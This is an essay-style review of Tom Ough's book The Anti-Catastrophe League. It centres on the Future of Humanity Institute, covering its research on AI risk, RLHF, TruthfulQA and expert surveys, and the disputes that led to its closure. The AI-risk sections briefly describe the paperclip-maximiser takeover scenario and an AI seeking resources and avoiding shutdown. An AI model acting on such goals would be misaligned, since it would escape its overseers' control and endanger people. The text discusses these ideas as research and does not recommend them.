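# Tom Ough's The Anti-Catastrophe League and its portrait of the people working on existential risk

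## The book, its author and how it was reported

*The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) is a non-fiction book by the British journalist Tom Ough about people trying to prevent global disasters. These range from asteroid strikes and volcanic winters to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and artificial intelligence that its makers cannot control. Most chapters cover one danger and follow someone who works on it. Chapter 8 is a history of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research institute at Oxford University that the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded in 2005 and the university closed on 16 April 2024.

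Mudlark, an imprint of HarperCollins, published *The Anti-Catastrophe League* in hardback on 17 July 2025 at £22. The paperback followed on 16 July 2026 at £10.99, and HarperCollins lists both at 336 pages. Some shops show other dates. The hardback was first planned for 3 July 2025, the date The Bookseller gave when it reported the deal in *Mudlark pre-empts book about the end of the world from Tom Ough*, and at least one British shop kept that date on its page. A New Zealand shop gives 27 October 2025 and an Australian one 28 October, which are probably the dates when copies reached local stock. HarperCollins also produced a trade paperback in 2025 for airport shops, export and Ireland, which is why some catalogues show a paperback a year early.

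### Terms

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of permanently destroying humanity's long-term potential. An AI system that escaped human control and killed everyone would be an example. Bostrom, who did most to establish the concept, said it "directs our attention to those things that could make a permanent difference" (Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, *Existential Risks Now to Yield AI Enrichment, Not Destruction*).

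A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a worldwide scale, whether or not humanity would recover. A volcanic eruption that dimmed the sun, ruined several harvests and killed hundreds of millions of people would qualify even if the survivors rebuilt. According to Live Forever Club's *Super-volcanos, Asteroids and Nuclear War* (2025), Ough made a similar distinction on a podcast that year, classing nuclear war and super-eruptions as catastrophic events that would damage civilisation severely without ending the species. The same type of hazard, such as an asteroid, can be either catastrophic or existential depending on its size.

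Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and calculation to find the ways of doing the most good. It first focused on poverty in the developing world. Longtermism is the view that protecting and improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Because human extinction would eliminate that future, effective altruists who accepted longtermism moved much of their money and labour into preventing extinction. They are a large part of the community Ough describes.

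### Contents

Two weeks after publication, Ough posted a chapter-by-chapter summary of the book on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site. The summary opened a question session, Tremlett and Ough's *AMA* (2025). Toby Tremlett hosted it, and Ough answered readers' questions on 6 August. The list below follows the summary.

| Chapter | Title | Hazard or subject | Main interviewee |
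|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | Defusing Doomsday | Basic concepts; stray Soviet nuclear material | Andy Weber, American diplomat |
| 1 | The Double Asteroid Redirection Test | Asteroid impact | None named |
| 2 | A Raging Star | Solar storms | John Kappenman, who warns of them |
| 3 | Stoppering a Supervolcano | Volcanic winter | Anders Sandberg, formerly of FHI |
| 4 | 'We Will Die, But We Will Sink Them All!' | Nuclear weapons | Rose Gottemoeller, American arms negotiator |
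| 5 | Feeding the Benighted | Famine under a darkened sky | David Denkenberger of ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters |
| 6 | Tearing off the Hairshirt | Climate change and clean power | Andrew Song, solar geoengineer |
| 7 | Supercritical | Geothermal energy | The founder of Quaise, a drilling company, and the scientist behind its method |
| 8 | The Misfit Prodigy | The Future of Humanity Institute | Nick Bostrom |
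| 9 | Disease X | An engineered pandemic | None named |
| 10 | The West Siberian Hat Factory – and Worse | Biological weapons | None named |
| 11 | The Race for Alignment | AI that does not do what its makers intend | Lee Sharkey and Neel Nanda, AI researchers |
| 12 | Poking the Shoggoth | AI governance | Insiders at 10 Downing Street and the UK AI Security Institute |
| 13 | Whistleblowers | Whistleblowing | Daniel Kokotajlo, co-author of the *AI 2027* scenario |
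| 14 | The Methuselarity | Ageing | Longevity researchers, not named |
| Conclusion | Existential Hope | Ough declined to give the ending away | – |

Three chapters (11 to 13) are about AI, if the one on whistleblowers is included because of its interviewee, and the history of FHI is partly about AI too. Three chapters cover natural hazards, two cover energy and climate, and two cover disease. Nuclear weapons, famine and ageing have a chapter each. No subject has a larger share than AI, but most of the book is about other subjects.

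The book's selection of topics is looser than the definitions. Ough himself calls solar storms a disputed case. Geothermal power is a partial remedy for climate change, not a hazard. Ageing is neither an existential nor a global catastrophic risk in the usual sense, because it kills individuals while the species survives. Ough includes it as "the one that'll get us all in the end", which is true, but including it makes the book about threats to each reader as well as threats to humanity.

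Chapter 8, *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), is the only chapter that anyone can read free and in full. Bostrom has posted it and its endnotes on his website with Ough's permission. The text comes from page proofs dated 21 June 2025, less than four weeks before publication, so it may differ slightly from the printed book. In the proofs, for instance, Ough says he will tell the story of the AI safety community in "Chapter 13", but in his later list it is in chapter 11. A shorter free version, *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, appeared in the magazine Asterisk in November 2024. For the other thirteen chapters, a reader without a copy has Ough's summaries of a few sentences each, the publisher's description and the reviews.

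### Ough's position

Ough worked at The Telegraph for nearly seven years. His publisher, HarperCollins, says that he has also worked at The Times and that he was among the first British journalists to write about the threat of AI, in 2016. The second claim is hard to check, but he was certainly early. In the mid-2010s he visited FHI for a newspaper, knocked on the philosopher Toby Ord's door, and talked with him about how distant descendants might harness whole galaxies for computing power. He recalls the visit with some embarrassment in chapter 8, where he describes "a breathless young newspaper reporter" and identifies himself as the reporter in a footnote.

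In 2022 he left The Telegraph and "moved into research on global catastrophic risks", as Ottsjö writes in a podcast note, *#37 The Anti-Catastrophe League*. HarperCollins says that he worked for a philanthropic advice organisation but does not name it. An undated author's note, Works in Progress' *Tom Ough*, lists him as a consultant for ARIA, the British government's agency for speculative research; the Swift Center, a forecasting group; and Effective Giving and Longview, which both advise donors. HarperCollins very probably means one of the last two. Another podcast's description, We Can Be Weirdos' *The Anti-Catastrophe League*, adds that he contributed research to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, and to Blueprint Biosecurity, which works on preventing pandemics.

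Ough is now a senior editor at UnHerd, a British online magazine, and co-host of Anglofuturism, a podcast about Britain's place in the future. He still writes about AI, and UnHerd published his *Analogue Andy doesn’t get AI* on 2 December 2026.

Much of the book grew out of magazine work. Ough thanked his agent for "plucking this idea from a magazine article", The Bookseller reported, and several chapters cover subjects he also wrote about as a journalist. He wrote about geothermal energy for Works in Progress, which may be why it gets its own chapter in a book about catastrophes. For Prospect, whose author page describes him as a freelance, he wrote about whether AI could make the next pandemic deadlier. His article on re-engineering the climate came out the day the book was published, according to his UnHerd author page.

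HarperCollins advertises Ough's closeness to the field, describing him as "embedded" in it. Chapter 8 benefits from that closeness, and a reporter new to the field in 2024 would have struggled to get much of its material. Ough talked at length with Bostrom and with Sandberg, who was one of FHI's first hires and stayed until the end. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a senior researcher, agreed to show him the resignation letter in which he had criticised Bostrom's management. Former staff spoke anonymously, and one described an internal document from 2019 in which colleagues had listed the ways FHI might end.

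The drawbacks are harder to measure. Ough has earned money from organisations that advise donors, and he also reports on work those donors' field has funded. He does not mention this work for the organisations in chapter 8, though the introduction would be a more natural place for it. In the forum session he named ARIA among Britain's recent government successes and did not mention his consultancy for it. The omission is small in an informal conversation, and the note about the consultancy is undated, so the work may have come before or after the session. But readers of his chapter on British AI governance would want to know about the tie.

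His sources also lean towards effective altruism and FHI. According to the forum's introduction to the session, many of the people in the book would be familiar to effective altruists. Sandberg appears in the volcano chapter as well as the FHI one, and the chapter on AI alignment begins by tracing FHI's influence. Ough sought comment from Oxford for chapter 8, but the university gave him only a general statement and the chair of the philosophy faculty declined to comment, so the chapter relies mostly on the institute's alumni.

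Chapter 8 reads as the work of a friendly reporter who looked for criticism of FHI and printed what he found. For the book, Ough added two outside assessments that were not in the magazine version. Carla Cremer, a former FHI research scholar, thinks a good part of its research was poor and perhaps harmful, while Seth Baum of the GCRI think tank gives it a mixed but mostly favourable assessment. Ough also cut a sentence from the opening that said insiders regarded FHI as needlessly difficult to deal with, "perhaps to its own ruin", but he kept the substance of the charge later in the chapter. He writes that Bostrom and his team are "deservedly" credited with making existential risk a serious academic subject.

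### Aims, and complaints about the milieu

When asked in the forum session what he hoped to achieve, Ough said he would call the book journalism rather than activism, "give or take the odd bit of loose talk" about the folly of not building more nuclear power stations. He had no particular goals for it and no clear idea of its audience, although somebody had told him it was a book for dads. He dropped his first title, *The Doom Busters*, after his agent pointed out that readers would need to know 1950s war films to get the pun.

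The disclaimer is fair in that Ough is not campaigning for any policy except nuclear power, but he does share the field's main premise. When the book deal was announced, he told The Bookseller that he considered humanity's effort to protect itself "the defining challenge of our time". Someone who thinks that is unlikely to spend many pages on whether the field's work is misconceived.

Another questioner asked for advice on writing about EA for outsiders. Ough replied that people take in information through stories, such as "stories about unusual people whose place in the world is at stake", and that EA writing tends to be long-winded and abstract. He advised writers to tell a story as they would in a pub, keeping only the parts that people find interesting. The chapter list suggests that he followed this advice himself. Kappenman is "a doubted prophet of doom". The Denkenberger chapter covers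 the psychological burden of planning for mass starvation as well as the logistics of feeding people.

Focusing on individuals makes an unfamiliar subject readable. It is less effective at showing how likely each danger is, or how many specialists agree with the person profiled, because a lone dissenter often makes a better story than a committee. Ough also conceded that books have become a less obvious medium for fast-moving subjects. This matters most for the three AI chapters, which he had finished by the summer of 2025. The paperback has the same number of pages, which leaves little room for an update.

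Ough's complaints about the people he writes about are mild in tone. One is that effective altruists think a great deal about the future but are poor at picturing "futures people actually want to live in", where they could feel they belonged. He thinks Anglofuturism does better because it draws on older aesthetics and allows for the natural pull of kinship. He anticipated that someone committed to strict moral impartiality would be unimpressed by a worldview built partly on kinship, and might find Anglofuturism whimsical "in a world that's on fire".

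The other concerns AI, which Ough worries could be safe in the sense of not wiping anybody out and still produce a world we would not choose. His example is the recommender algorithm, the software that decides what a social media user sees next. He considers it extractive already, and more powerful AI could make it more so. He would like researchers to give more attention to AI that is "conducive to fulfilment", but admits he has no idea what it would look like. He also wants to avoid paternalism, which is difficult because somebody has to decide what counts as fulfilment.

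How far this departs from the field's thinking depends on whether the bad outcome could be reversed. Existential risk, as Bostrom uses the term, includes the permanent loss of humanity's potential, so it already covers a dismal world with no way out, even if everyone survived. It does not cover a dismal world that people could later put right, and there Ough has identified a possibility that a focus on extinction tends to miss. Neither complaint disputes the field's view of how great the dangers are, which Ough largely accepts. He objects that the field's members have thought too little about what they are saving people for.

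## What the Future of Humanity Institute attempted, and what it achieved

Bostrom came to the study of human extinction through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to radically improve human biology, minds and lifespans. In the 1990s he joined the Extropians, an online transhumanist group, and in 1998 he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association. By 2001 he was writing about existential risks, and Ough recounts that Bostrom presented nanotechnology and machine intelligence as dangers that could stop humanity from reaching a transhuman future.

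In 2003 Bostrom turned this outlook into an argument in his paper "Astronomical Waste". If other galaxies could one day support happy lives, every century of delay in settling them loses a vast number of possible people, at least 10^46 for our own supercluster of galaxies by a speculative estimate he quoted. Bostrom concluded that avoiding extinction matters far more than speed, because a century is a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, while extinction would eliminate all of it. The argument only works for someone who counts the absence of possible people as a loss, which many philosophers do not.

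By then Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow at Oxford. Julian Savulescu, another philosopher interested in human enhancement, told him that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur turned futurist, planned to fund research on the future there. Bostrom made his case to the university's development office. FHI legend has it that he won Martin over at a donors' dinner, but Bostrom says there was no single turning point. Martin, who died in 2013, gave Oxford more than £70 million in 2005, then the largest gift in its history. FHI's share was enough to fund a few people for three years. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, an insider's history by Sandberg (2024), puts Martin's initial funding and its extensions at £1.3 million between 2006 and 2012, less than 2% of £70 million.

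Anders Sandberg, a computational neuroscientist and fellow Extropian, arrived in January 2006. Toby Ord, a computer scientist turned philosopher, was another early choice and went on to co-found effective altruism. Ough also calls Eric Drexler, the engineer best known for his work on nanotechnology, an early hire, but Sandberg dates Drexler's arrival to 2011. For its first few years FHI had three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, a smaller group than the chapter suggests.

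### The method

Bostrom looked for people who could work on questions that had no accepted method, and he cared more about their general ability than their discipline. He gave them contracts of two or three years. According to Sandberg, Oxford makes it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts let FHI risk hiring unusual people. FHI offered an extension to only about 30% of those it hired.

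Next he tried to protect them from ordinary academic duties. Nobody had to teach, and the pressure to publish in journals fell over time. In the early years, though, he only partly succeeded. Money was short, so researchers wrote papers that other academics would recognise and took on projects that funders wanted. Between November 2005 and July 2007 they produced 40 journal papers and five books. From 2006 to 2008 a large European grant paid for work on the ethics of cognitive enhancement, and later the reinsurer Amlin paid £0.9 million for research on risk models in insurance. The freedom Ough describes depended on unrestricted donations, most of which came after 2014.

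FHI members chose topics where a few extra researchers would make the most difference, and they were willing to drop a subject on the same grounds. By about 2010 the debate on human enhancement had settled into fixed positions, and AI and global catastrophes seemed more important, so most of them moved on.

They then had to show that a strange question could be answered. For example, in 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Michael Bonsall published work on the natural rate of human extinction. Our species is roughly 200,000 years old. If natural hazards had carried even a one-in-10,000 chance of extinction each year, the odds of lasting that long would have been about one in 500 million. The true natural risk is therefore probably much lower, and the larger dangers are likely to be man-made. But only survivors can do this calculation, which could bias the result, and FHI researchers spent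 years working on how to correct for that.

FHI planned to let go of a subject once outsiders had taken it up. Sandberg compares the institute to a greenhouse that raised seedlings for planting elsewhere.

### AI risk as the main case

In 2009 Bostrom began a book about existential risk, but the chapter on AI outgrew the rest and became *Superintelligence*, which Oxford University Press published in 2014. FHI circulated an early manuscript at a conference in January 2011, where Demis Hassabis, whose company DeepMind was newly founded, gave a talk. FHI also hired two technical AI safety researchers, Stuart Armstrong in 2011 and Daniel Dewey in 2012.

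Its case for worry relies on two ideas that FHI researchers had set out in earlier papers. The first is that intelligence and goals are independent, so a very capable system need not have good aims. The second is that many different goals make the same intermediate steps useful, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. Bostrom had already combined these ideas in a 2003 thought experiment, the paperclip maximiser. An AI told to increase a factory's paperclip output improves itself until it can convert first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. Its goal gives it no reason to spare people, even though it has no malice towards them.

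*Superintelligence* became a bestseller, and Elon Musk and Bill Gates praised it. Musk then made a donation that Ough calls the first major funding for technical work on AI safety. That donation is probably part of the $1.8 million that FHI researchers received in 2015 from the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that Musk had funded. Open Philanthropy, a foundation inspired by effective altruism, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI never spent a large part of the second grant, because the philosophy faculty restricted its hiring.

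Some researchers also studied why developers might neglect safety even if safe AI were possible. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled teams that can gain speed by cutting safety. When the winner takes everything, each team has an incentive to take more risk. The political scientist Allan Dafoe started FHI's Governance of AI Program in 2017, and it grew into the institute's largest team. In 2021 it left to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Such departures were part of FHI's method, but Sandberg says the team also left to escape the faculty's rules. GovAI is the clearest success of the greenhouse model. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a growing number of requests for expert advice, including from AI companies writing their safety policies.

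Just before the pandemic, FHI had about 40 staff, including a team working on biological threats. In March 2020, Ord published *The Precipice*, a survey of existential risks for general readers.

### Three claims of credit

Ough writes that FHI researchers were among the first to do empirical work on AI alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend). He supports this with three examples, and FHI's part in them varies a good deal.

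The most famous is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method of training AI on people's judgments of its behaviour. Ough says that Jan Leike and Paul Christiano helped create it "after a period at FHI". (His magazine version named only Leike.) The key paper is Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They showed people pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a computer game, and asked which was better. A reward model learned to predict the answers, and the AI was trained to score well on that model. If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of A and B, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is:

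e^A / (e^A + e^B)

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour.

Christiano was at OpenAI by then and Leike at DeepMind, and none of the six authors gave FHI as an affiliation. They credited a long line of earlier research on learning from human ratings, and described their own contribution as making it work for modern deep learning. The paper shows little sign of FHI's influence. Christiano and colleagues cited *Superintelligence* as one of three sources for the worry about misaligned AI, and thanked Owain Evans of FHI, among others, for reading a draft. Ough's wording is accurate, but the method is weak evidence for what FHI itself did. A better example would have been *Trial without Error* (2017), which Sandberg lists among FHI's own work. In it, William Saunders, Evans and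 colleagues studied how human intervention could keep a learning system safe.

FHI has a stronger claim to TruthfulQA, a test of whether language models repeat common falsehoods. Ough says Evans produced it with two research scholars. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) lists Stephanie Lin and Evans at Oxford but Jacob Hilton at OpenAI. The three wrote 817 questions that some people would answer wrongly, such as what happens if you smash a mirror. The best model they tested gave truthful answers 58% of the time, against 94% for a human participant. Larger models generally did worse, apparently because they were better at imitating what people write, including superstitions. The scoring was generous, since "no comment" counted as truthful. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative.

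Ough adds that major developers still use the benchmark, but his endnote cites only the TruthfulQA paper. The paper reports results for early models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI, which shows that the benchmark mattered to developers at the start of the decade. It is unclear whether they still rely on it in late 2026. The questions and answers have been public for five years and may well be in the training data of current models, in which case a high score would be weak evidence of truthfulness.

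The third example is Katja Grace's work on what AI researchers expect. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a 2016 survey of 352 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people within 45 years. The median respondent put a 5% probability on an extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction. But the answers depended heavily on the wording. When the question was about automating every occupation, which is logically similar, the combined forecast reached a 50% chance only after 122 years.

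The 2016 survey was substantially FHI work, since three of its five authors, Grace, Dafoe and Evans, listed FHI as an affiliation, although Grace also listed AI Impacts and Dafoe also listed Yale. It had a precedent at FHI. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a poll of four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. Ough says that Grace, Evans and others began the project that became AI Impacts, but according to his own endnote AI Impacts had a website in December 2014, well before the 2016 survey. The surveys later moved away from Oxford. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) reports forecasts that 2,778 researchers gave in October 2023, and only one of its nine authors was at Oxford.

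Sandberg claims that FHI pioneered such surveys. FHI was certainly early, but Seth Baum, whom Ough quotes as an outside judge of FHI, published an expert assessment with two colleagues in 2011, the same year as FHI's first survey report.

### Would it have happened anyway?

In a passage he added for the book, Ough considers FHI's counterfactual impact, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. He argues that the world would still have invented AI governance and eventually considered whether digital minds could have feelings. But he thinks it would have had less talent and expertise, and been slower to notice the dangers of rogue and misused AI.

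The first half of this is convincing. Progress in machine learning during the 2010s would have raised questions about control and regulation no matter who was working in Oxford. Sandberg concedes that people outside FHI did most of the field-building on many of its topics. Learning from human feedback had its own history in computer science.

The claim about talent is harder to test. A list of distinguished alumni overstates FHI's effect, because people as able as Leike and Dafoe would have had careers anyway. The effect depends on how many of them would have chosen these subjects without FHI. It offered paid time to work on existential risk when, by Ough's account, no other institute of its kind existed, and from 2018 its Research Scholars Programme gave young researchers two years to find a direction. FHI probably did bring people into the field sooner. Cambridge's Centre for the Study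 of Existential Risk, which dates from 2012, is weak evidence that others would have filled the gap, because an FHI administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, helped to set it up and became its first executive director. Ough does not estimate how many years FHI saved, and there is no obvious way to do so.

The institute's early start was only a benefit if its work was good, and Carla Cremer, the former research scholar, thinks much of it was not. She objects to treating AI, pandemics and climate change as separate existential risks, and thinks researchers should study the actors, institutions and incentives that raise the overall level of risk. Ough gives the example of factory farming, which makes animal diseases more likely to jump to humans. Farmers keep the profits from a danger that everyone shares. A researcher who studies pandemics in isolation will recommend better masks, while one who follows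 Cremer's approach will study the farms.

FHI's usual reply, according to Ough, is that looking upstream is legitimate but unlikely to bring quick results, especially for a small institution. The point about size is reasonable, but the concern about speed is odd coming from an institute that studied the settlement of other galaxies and, in Sandberg's account, owed its successes to taking a long view. A better reply would have been to cite *Racing to the Precipice*, which is about how competition produces danger and is close to what Cremer asks for. Ough does not mention it. Cremer's complaint about balance may still be right, since most of FHI's research groups did follow the boxes. Her charge of low quality is difficult to assess because the chapter gives no example of a bad paper. Baum, who disagrees with her at least in part, told Ough that FHI had backed up its public prominence with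 significant research.

Baum himself thinks the paperclip maximiser has dated, because AI is heading towards many systems instead of a single one that breaks out and takes over. Drexler had argued similarly at FHI in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), saying that a collection of AI services could do most useful work without any one system pursuing goals of its own. Baum added that calling Bostrom's forecast a mistake would be "a little harsh", and that AI might still develop as Bostrom predicted.

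It has partly turned that way. In April 2026, the longest software tasks that AI agents could complete with 80% success took a human expert about an hour and a half, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). By December, agents were often finishing tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Systems that pursue a goal through many steps are now ordinary products, so that part of Bostrom's picture looks less dated than it did when Baum spoke. But several companies make them, and they run in large numbers, as Baum expected.

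*Superintelligence* may also have encouraged the people it was meant to warn. In February 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, called it "the best thing I've seen" on AI risk. By the end of the year he had co-founded OpenAI. Ough suggests that Altman and other chief executives might have been less aware of the power of advanced AI if Bostrom had described it less vividly. The timing fits, but Hassabis had founded DeepMind before the book came out, so at least one leading builder did not need its encouragement. And if FHI deserves less credit because AI governance would have arrived without it, it also deserves less blame, because ambitious AI companies probably would have arrived too.

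Bostrom told Ough that it is too early to say whether FHI did good, comparing the question to the one about the French Revolution. Reactions to its work will provoke further reactions, he said, and nobody can yet see where they will lead. He was more confident that FHI had helped people to think about such matters sooner, which is good if thinking about them is good. He had reason to be cautious. FHI researchers used the term "crucial consideration" for a fact that could reverse the value of a whole plan, such as finding out that you have been holding the map upside down. If *Superintelligence* led more people to build AI than it made cautious, that would be such a fact about FHI, and nobody has the evidence to settle whether it did.

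## Why the institute closed, and how well the book explains it

FHI spent its last years in a dispute with its university. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed the institute, also administered its staff and money, so FHI could not appoint anyone or spend a grant without the faculty's cooperation. Ough tells the story well, but almost entirely as FHI's staff saw it.

### From 2018 to the closure

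Chris Timpson became chair of the faculty in 2018, and several FHI staff told Ough that relations worsened after that. In 2019 some of them listed threats to the institute in a shared document and voted on them. Many of the threats they suggested were administrative, including a hiring freeze.

From late 2020, FHI could no longer take on staff or research scholars, or raise money. Ough writes that the university imposed the hiring freeze, while Sandberg attributes both the hiring and fundraising freezes to the faculty. Ough does not resolve this difference, which matters for working out who wanted FHI gone.

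A hiring freeze harmed FHI more than it would have harmed most departments because FHI's contracts were short, so its staff would shrink even if nobody resigned. FHI negotiated occasional exceptions to the freeze, but it was back to its 2017 size by June 2022, when the senior administrator Tanya Singh left. Ough does not connect the short contracts with the decline, but they explain how FHI could have ended without anyone deciding to close it. Bostrom told Ough he had imagined the faculty would "let us bleed out".

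Owen Cotton-Barratt, who had built the Research Scholars Programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom, which he shared with FHI staff and some allies, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership and criticised his management. He wrote that Bostrom delegated badly, did not care to put effort into communicating with staff, and put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though Cotton-Barratt did not send it there. Bostrom told Ough that it was well-meaning but set FHI back administratively by about a year.

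By then effective altruism had a new and very rich donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX from the Bahamas and planned to give large sums to longtermist causes. In the summer of 2022 people from FHI's building were constantly flying there and back. FTX collapsed that November, and his customers learned that he had defrauded them. The scandal hurt the reputation of everyone associated with him, and FHI now shared its building with the Centre for Effective Altruism.

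### The 1996 email

Two months later Bostrom himself made the news over an email he had sent to the Extropians' mailing list in 1996, aged 23, during a discussion of offensive ways of speaking. He said he liked bluntness, gave as an example the claim that Black people are less intelligent than white people, and said he thought it was true. He added that he did not dislike Black people or think it right to treat them badly. He wrote that most listeners would hear the claim as hatred, and used a racial slur to show what they would hear.

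In January 2023 Bostrom learned that somebody was searching the list's archive for embarrassing material. Ough identifies the searcher as Émile P. Torres, a former longtermist who had become a critic of the movement. Bostrom published the message first, with a statement titled *Apology for an Old Email*, dated 9 January. In it he repudiated the message and said he had apologised for it within 24 hours in 1996. He called it deeply unfair that unequal education, nutrition and health care sometimes lead to differences in cognitive capacity, and left it to others to debate whether genes also play a part in differences between groups. He rejected eugenics in the usual sense of the word but favoured giving parents wide choice over genetic screening of embryos.

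Torres and other critics took the email and the apology as evidence that a hateful form of eugenics motivates longtermism. Some FHI staff disliked the apology too, and one alumnus called it "insensitive".

The apology gave critics more to object to than the email alone. Bostrom wrote that the email did not accurately represent his views "then or now", which is hard to reconcile with his saying in it that he believed the claim. Ough does not mention this. Bostrom also declined to take a position on the genetic explanation, which some readers wanted him to reject. But one man's email is weak evidence of what motivates a whole movement. Toby Ord, for instance, came to longtermism after years of trying to get money to the best charities fighting neglected diseases in poor countries.

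The university suspended Bostrom while it and the faculty investigated. He could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI work, and the university refused to discuss the institute's position with his staff because that was a matter for the director. On 10 August 2023 the university told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. The public has seen only an excerpt of the finding, which Bostrom added to his statement with a cut in the middle, so it is unclear whether the investigators criticised him on other grounds.

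### The end

Senior staff had been looking for a solution for some time. They discussed joining one of Oxford's colleges, leaving the university altogether, and hiring a chief executive to manage FHI while Bostrom directed the research. They also held talks with the Faculty of Physics about a transfer. None of this worked. Staff valued the Oxford connection too much to leave easily, and they suspected the philosophy faculty of sabotaging the transfer, though Ough offers no evidence for this.

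In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Sandberg reports this, as does FHI's closing statement, which 404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI Existential Risk Research Shuts Down* quotes. Ough's chapter opens with that statement but omits the decision. He moves from Bostrom's return to work and the failed rescue plans to a day in March 2024, when a university IT worker told the AI researcher Lewis Hammond that FHI was closing and that he would have to hand back his computer. The scene is good and suggests how badly the university communicated, but without the earlier decision, the closure looks more sudden than it was.

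FHI closed on 16 April 2024. At a pub gathering that staff call the wake, Ord said the institute's death had been "over-determined", meaning that it had more than enough causes.

### Competing explanations

Oxford has given two reasons, neither of them detailed. Its public statement, which the Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute* also carried, mentions a regular review of "the best structures for conducting our academic research". According to Bostrom, the university said privately that it did not have the operational bandwidth to manage FHI and that the email had nothing to do with the decision. Ough points out that Oxford has not contradicted Bostrom's account, but this is weak support because Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions by resending the public statement.

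FHI's staff blamed the faculty, believing it intended the freezes to stifle their work. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism suspected a personal grudge. The best-known evidence is a joke unit of measurement, "the Oxford", equal to the work of reading and writing 308 emails. An FHI administrator needed that many to get one small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. The number is absurd, but it would be better evidence of hostility if anyone had counted the emails for another institute's grant, since Oxford may be this slow with everybody.

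Sandberg's account partly supports the university's version. Open Philanthropy's 2018 grant, much of which FHI never spent, was based on what was then the largest donation in the faculty's history. He blames the unspent money on the freezes, but also on the faculty's limited administrative capacity for hiring. The faculty's inability to process its largest donation shows that it did lack administrative capacity, whatever it thought of FHI.

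A second grant never arrived. In the first wave of COVID-19, the FHI researcher Jan Kulveit led a forecasting project that, according to Sandberg, reached 10,000 users a day and gave tailored analysis to officials in several governments. Kulveit wanted to extend it to medium-range forecasts for the whole world, with warnings of a second wave, and a donor offered the money. The university found it too difficult to accept, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers, and the expansion never happened. Ough presents this as a case where, in the staff's view, people died because of bureaucracy. That is possible, but it depends on whether the forecasts would have been right and whether governments would have acted on them. Kulveit himself commented more mildly that there was a mismatch between the speed of the crisis and the speed at which universities process grants.

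There is also good evidence that FHI was difficult to work with. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an administrator there in the early 2010s, wrote that in his time "FHI constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative", so the trouble began well before Timpson became chair. Most of the known offences were small, such as using Gmail instead of Outlook and travelling without risk assessments. A larger one was asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. FHI staff say this was badly received, understandably, since the request bypassed the faculty and came from FHI's funder.

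Sandberg largely accepts this criticism. He writes that FHI "did not invest enough in university politics" and several times misjudged how people elsewhere in Oxford would receive its messages. He was at FHI almost from the start and is plainly sorry to see it go, so his admission deserves more weight than a similar remark from a critic.

Bostrom was responsible for much of that neglect. By all accounts he spent little time on the faculty, and even his own staff found him hard to reach. Singh, who worked closely with him for some of her five years, knocked on his door only seven or eight times. His distance suited an institute of four people, but Sandberg says that FHI needed more internal structure as it grew and "somewhat failed" to create it gracefully. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar, goes further, saying that Bostrom's autocratic leadership overrode signs that things were going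 wrong. She thinks his stubbornness, a virtue in a philosopher, was a fault in the head of an institute. Her account is persuasive, although Ough gives no example of a warning that Bostrom ignored. Cotton-Barratt's letter is better evidence, because he wrote it at the time to someone he admired.

FHI and the faculty also disagreed about what counted as good work, which better manners would not have changed. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that the faculty valued well-cited papers in prestigious journals, while FHI valued "cool ideas that could improve the world". The rules made this worse. Sandberg says it was nearly impossible to arrange senior appointments for people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, and FHI employed many more non-philosophers than philosophers. Bostrom wanted to change direction quickly, whereas he described the faculty as hiring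 someone to teach ancient philosophy and replacing them 40 years later with someone else to teach the same subject. This is a caricature, but a department with a syllabus to teach does have to plan that way.

The dates make reputational damage the easiest explanation to limit. The freeze began about two years before FTX collapsed and more than two years before Bostrom's apology, so neither scandal can have caused the freeze. They could still have made it harder to rescue FHI. The Daily Beast's *Nick Bostrom, Oxford Philosopher, Admits Writing Racist N-Word Email* and similar coverage gave any college or faculty considering taking in the institute a reason to hesitate. The university denied that the email played a part, which may be true of the formal decision but may not account for such hesitation.

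Most likely, FHI outgrew a department that had never been a good fit for it, and Bostrom neglected the relationship when it most needed attention. The freeze then caused most of the damage. Only people on the faculty's side could say whether it imposed the freeze out of hostility or because it could not cope.

### The missing witnesses

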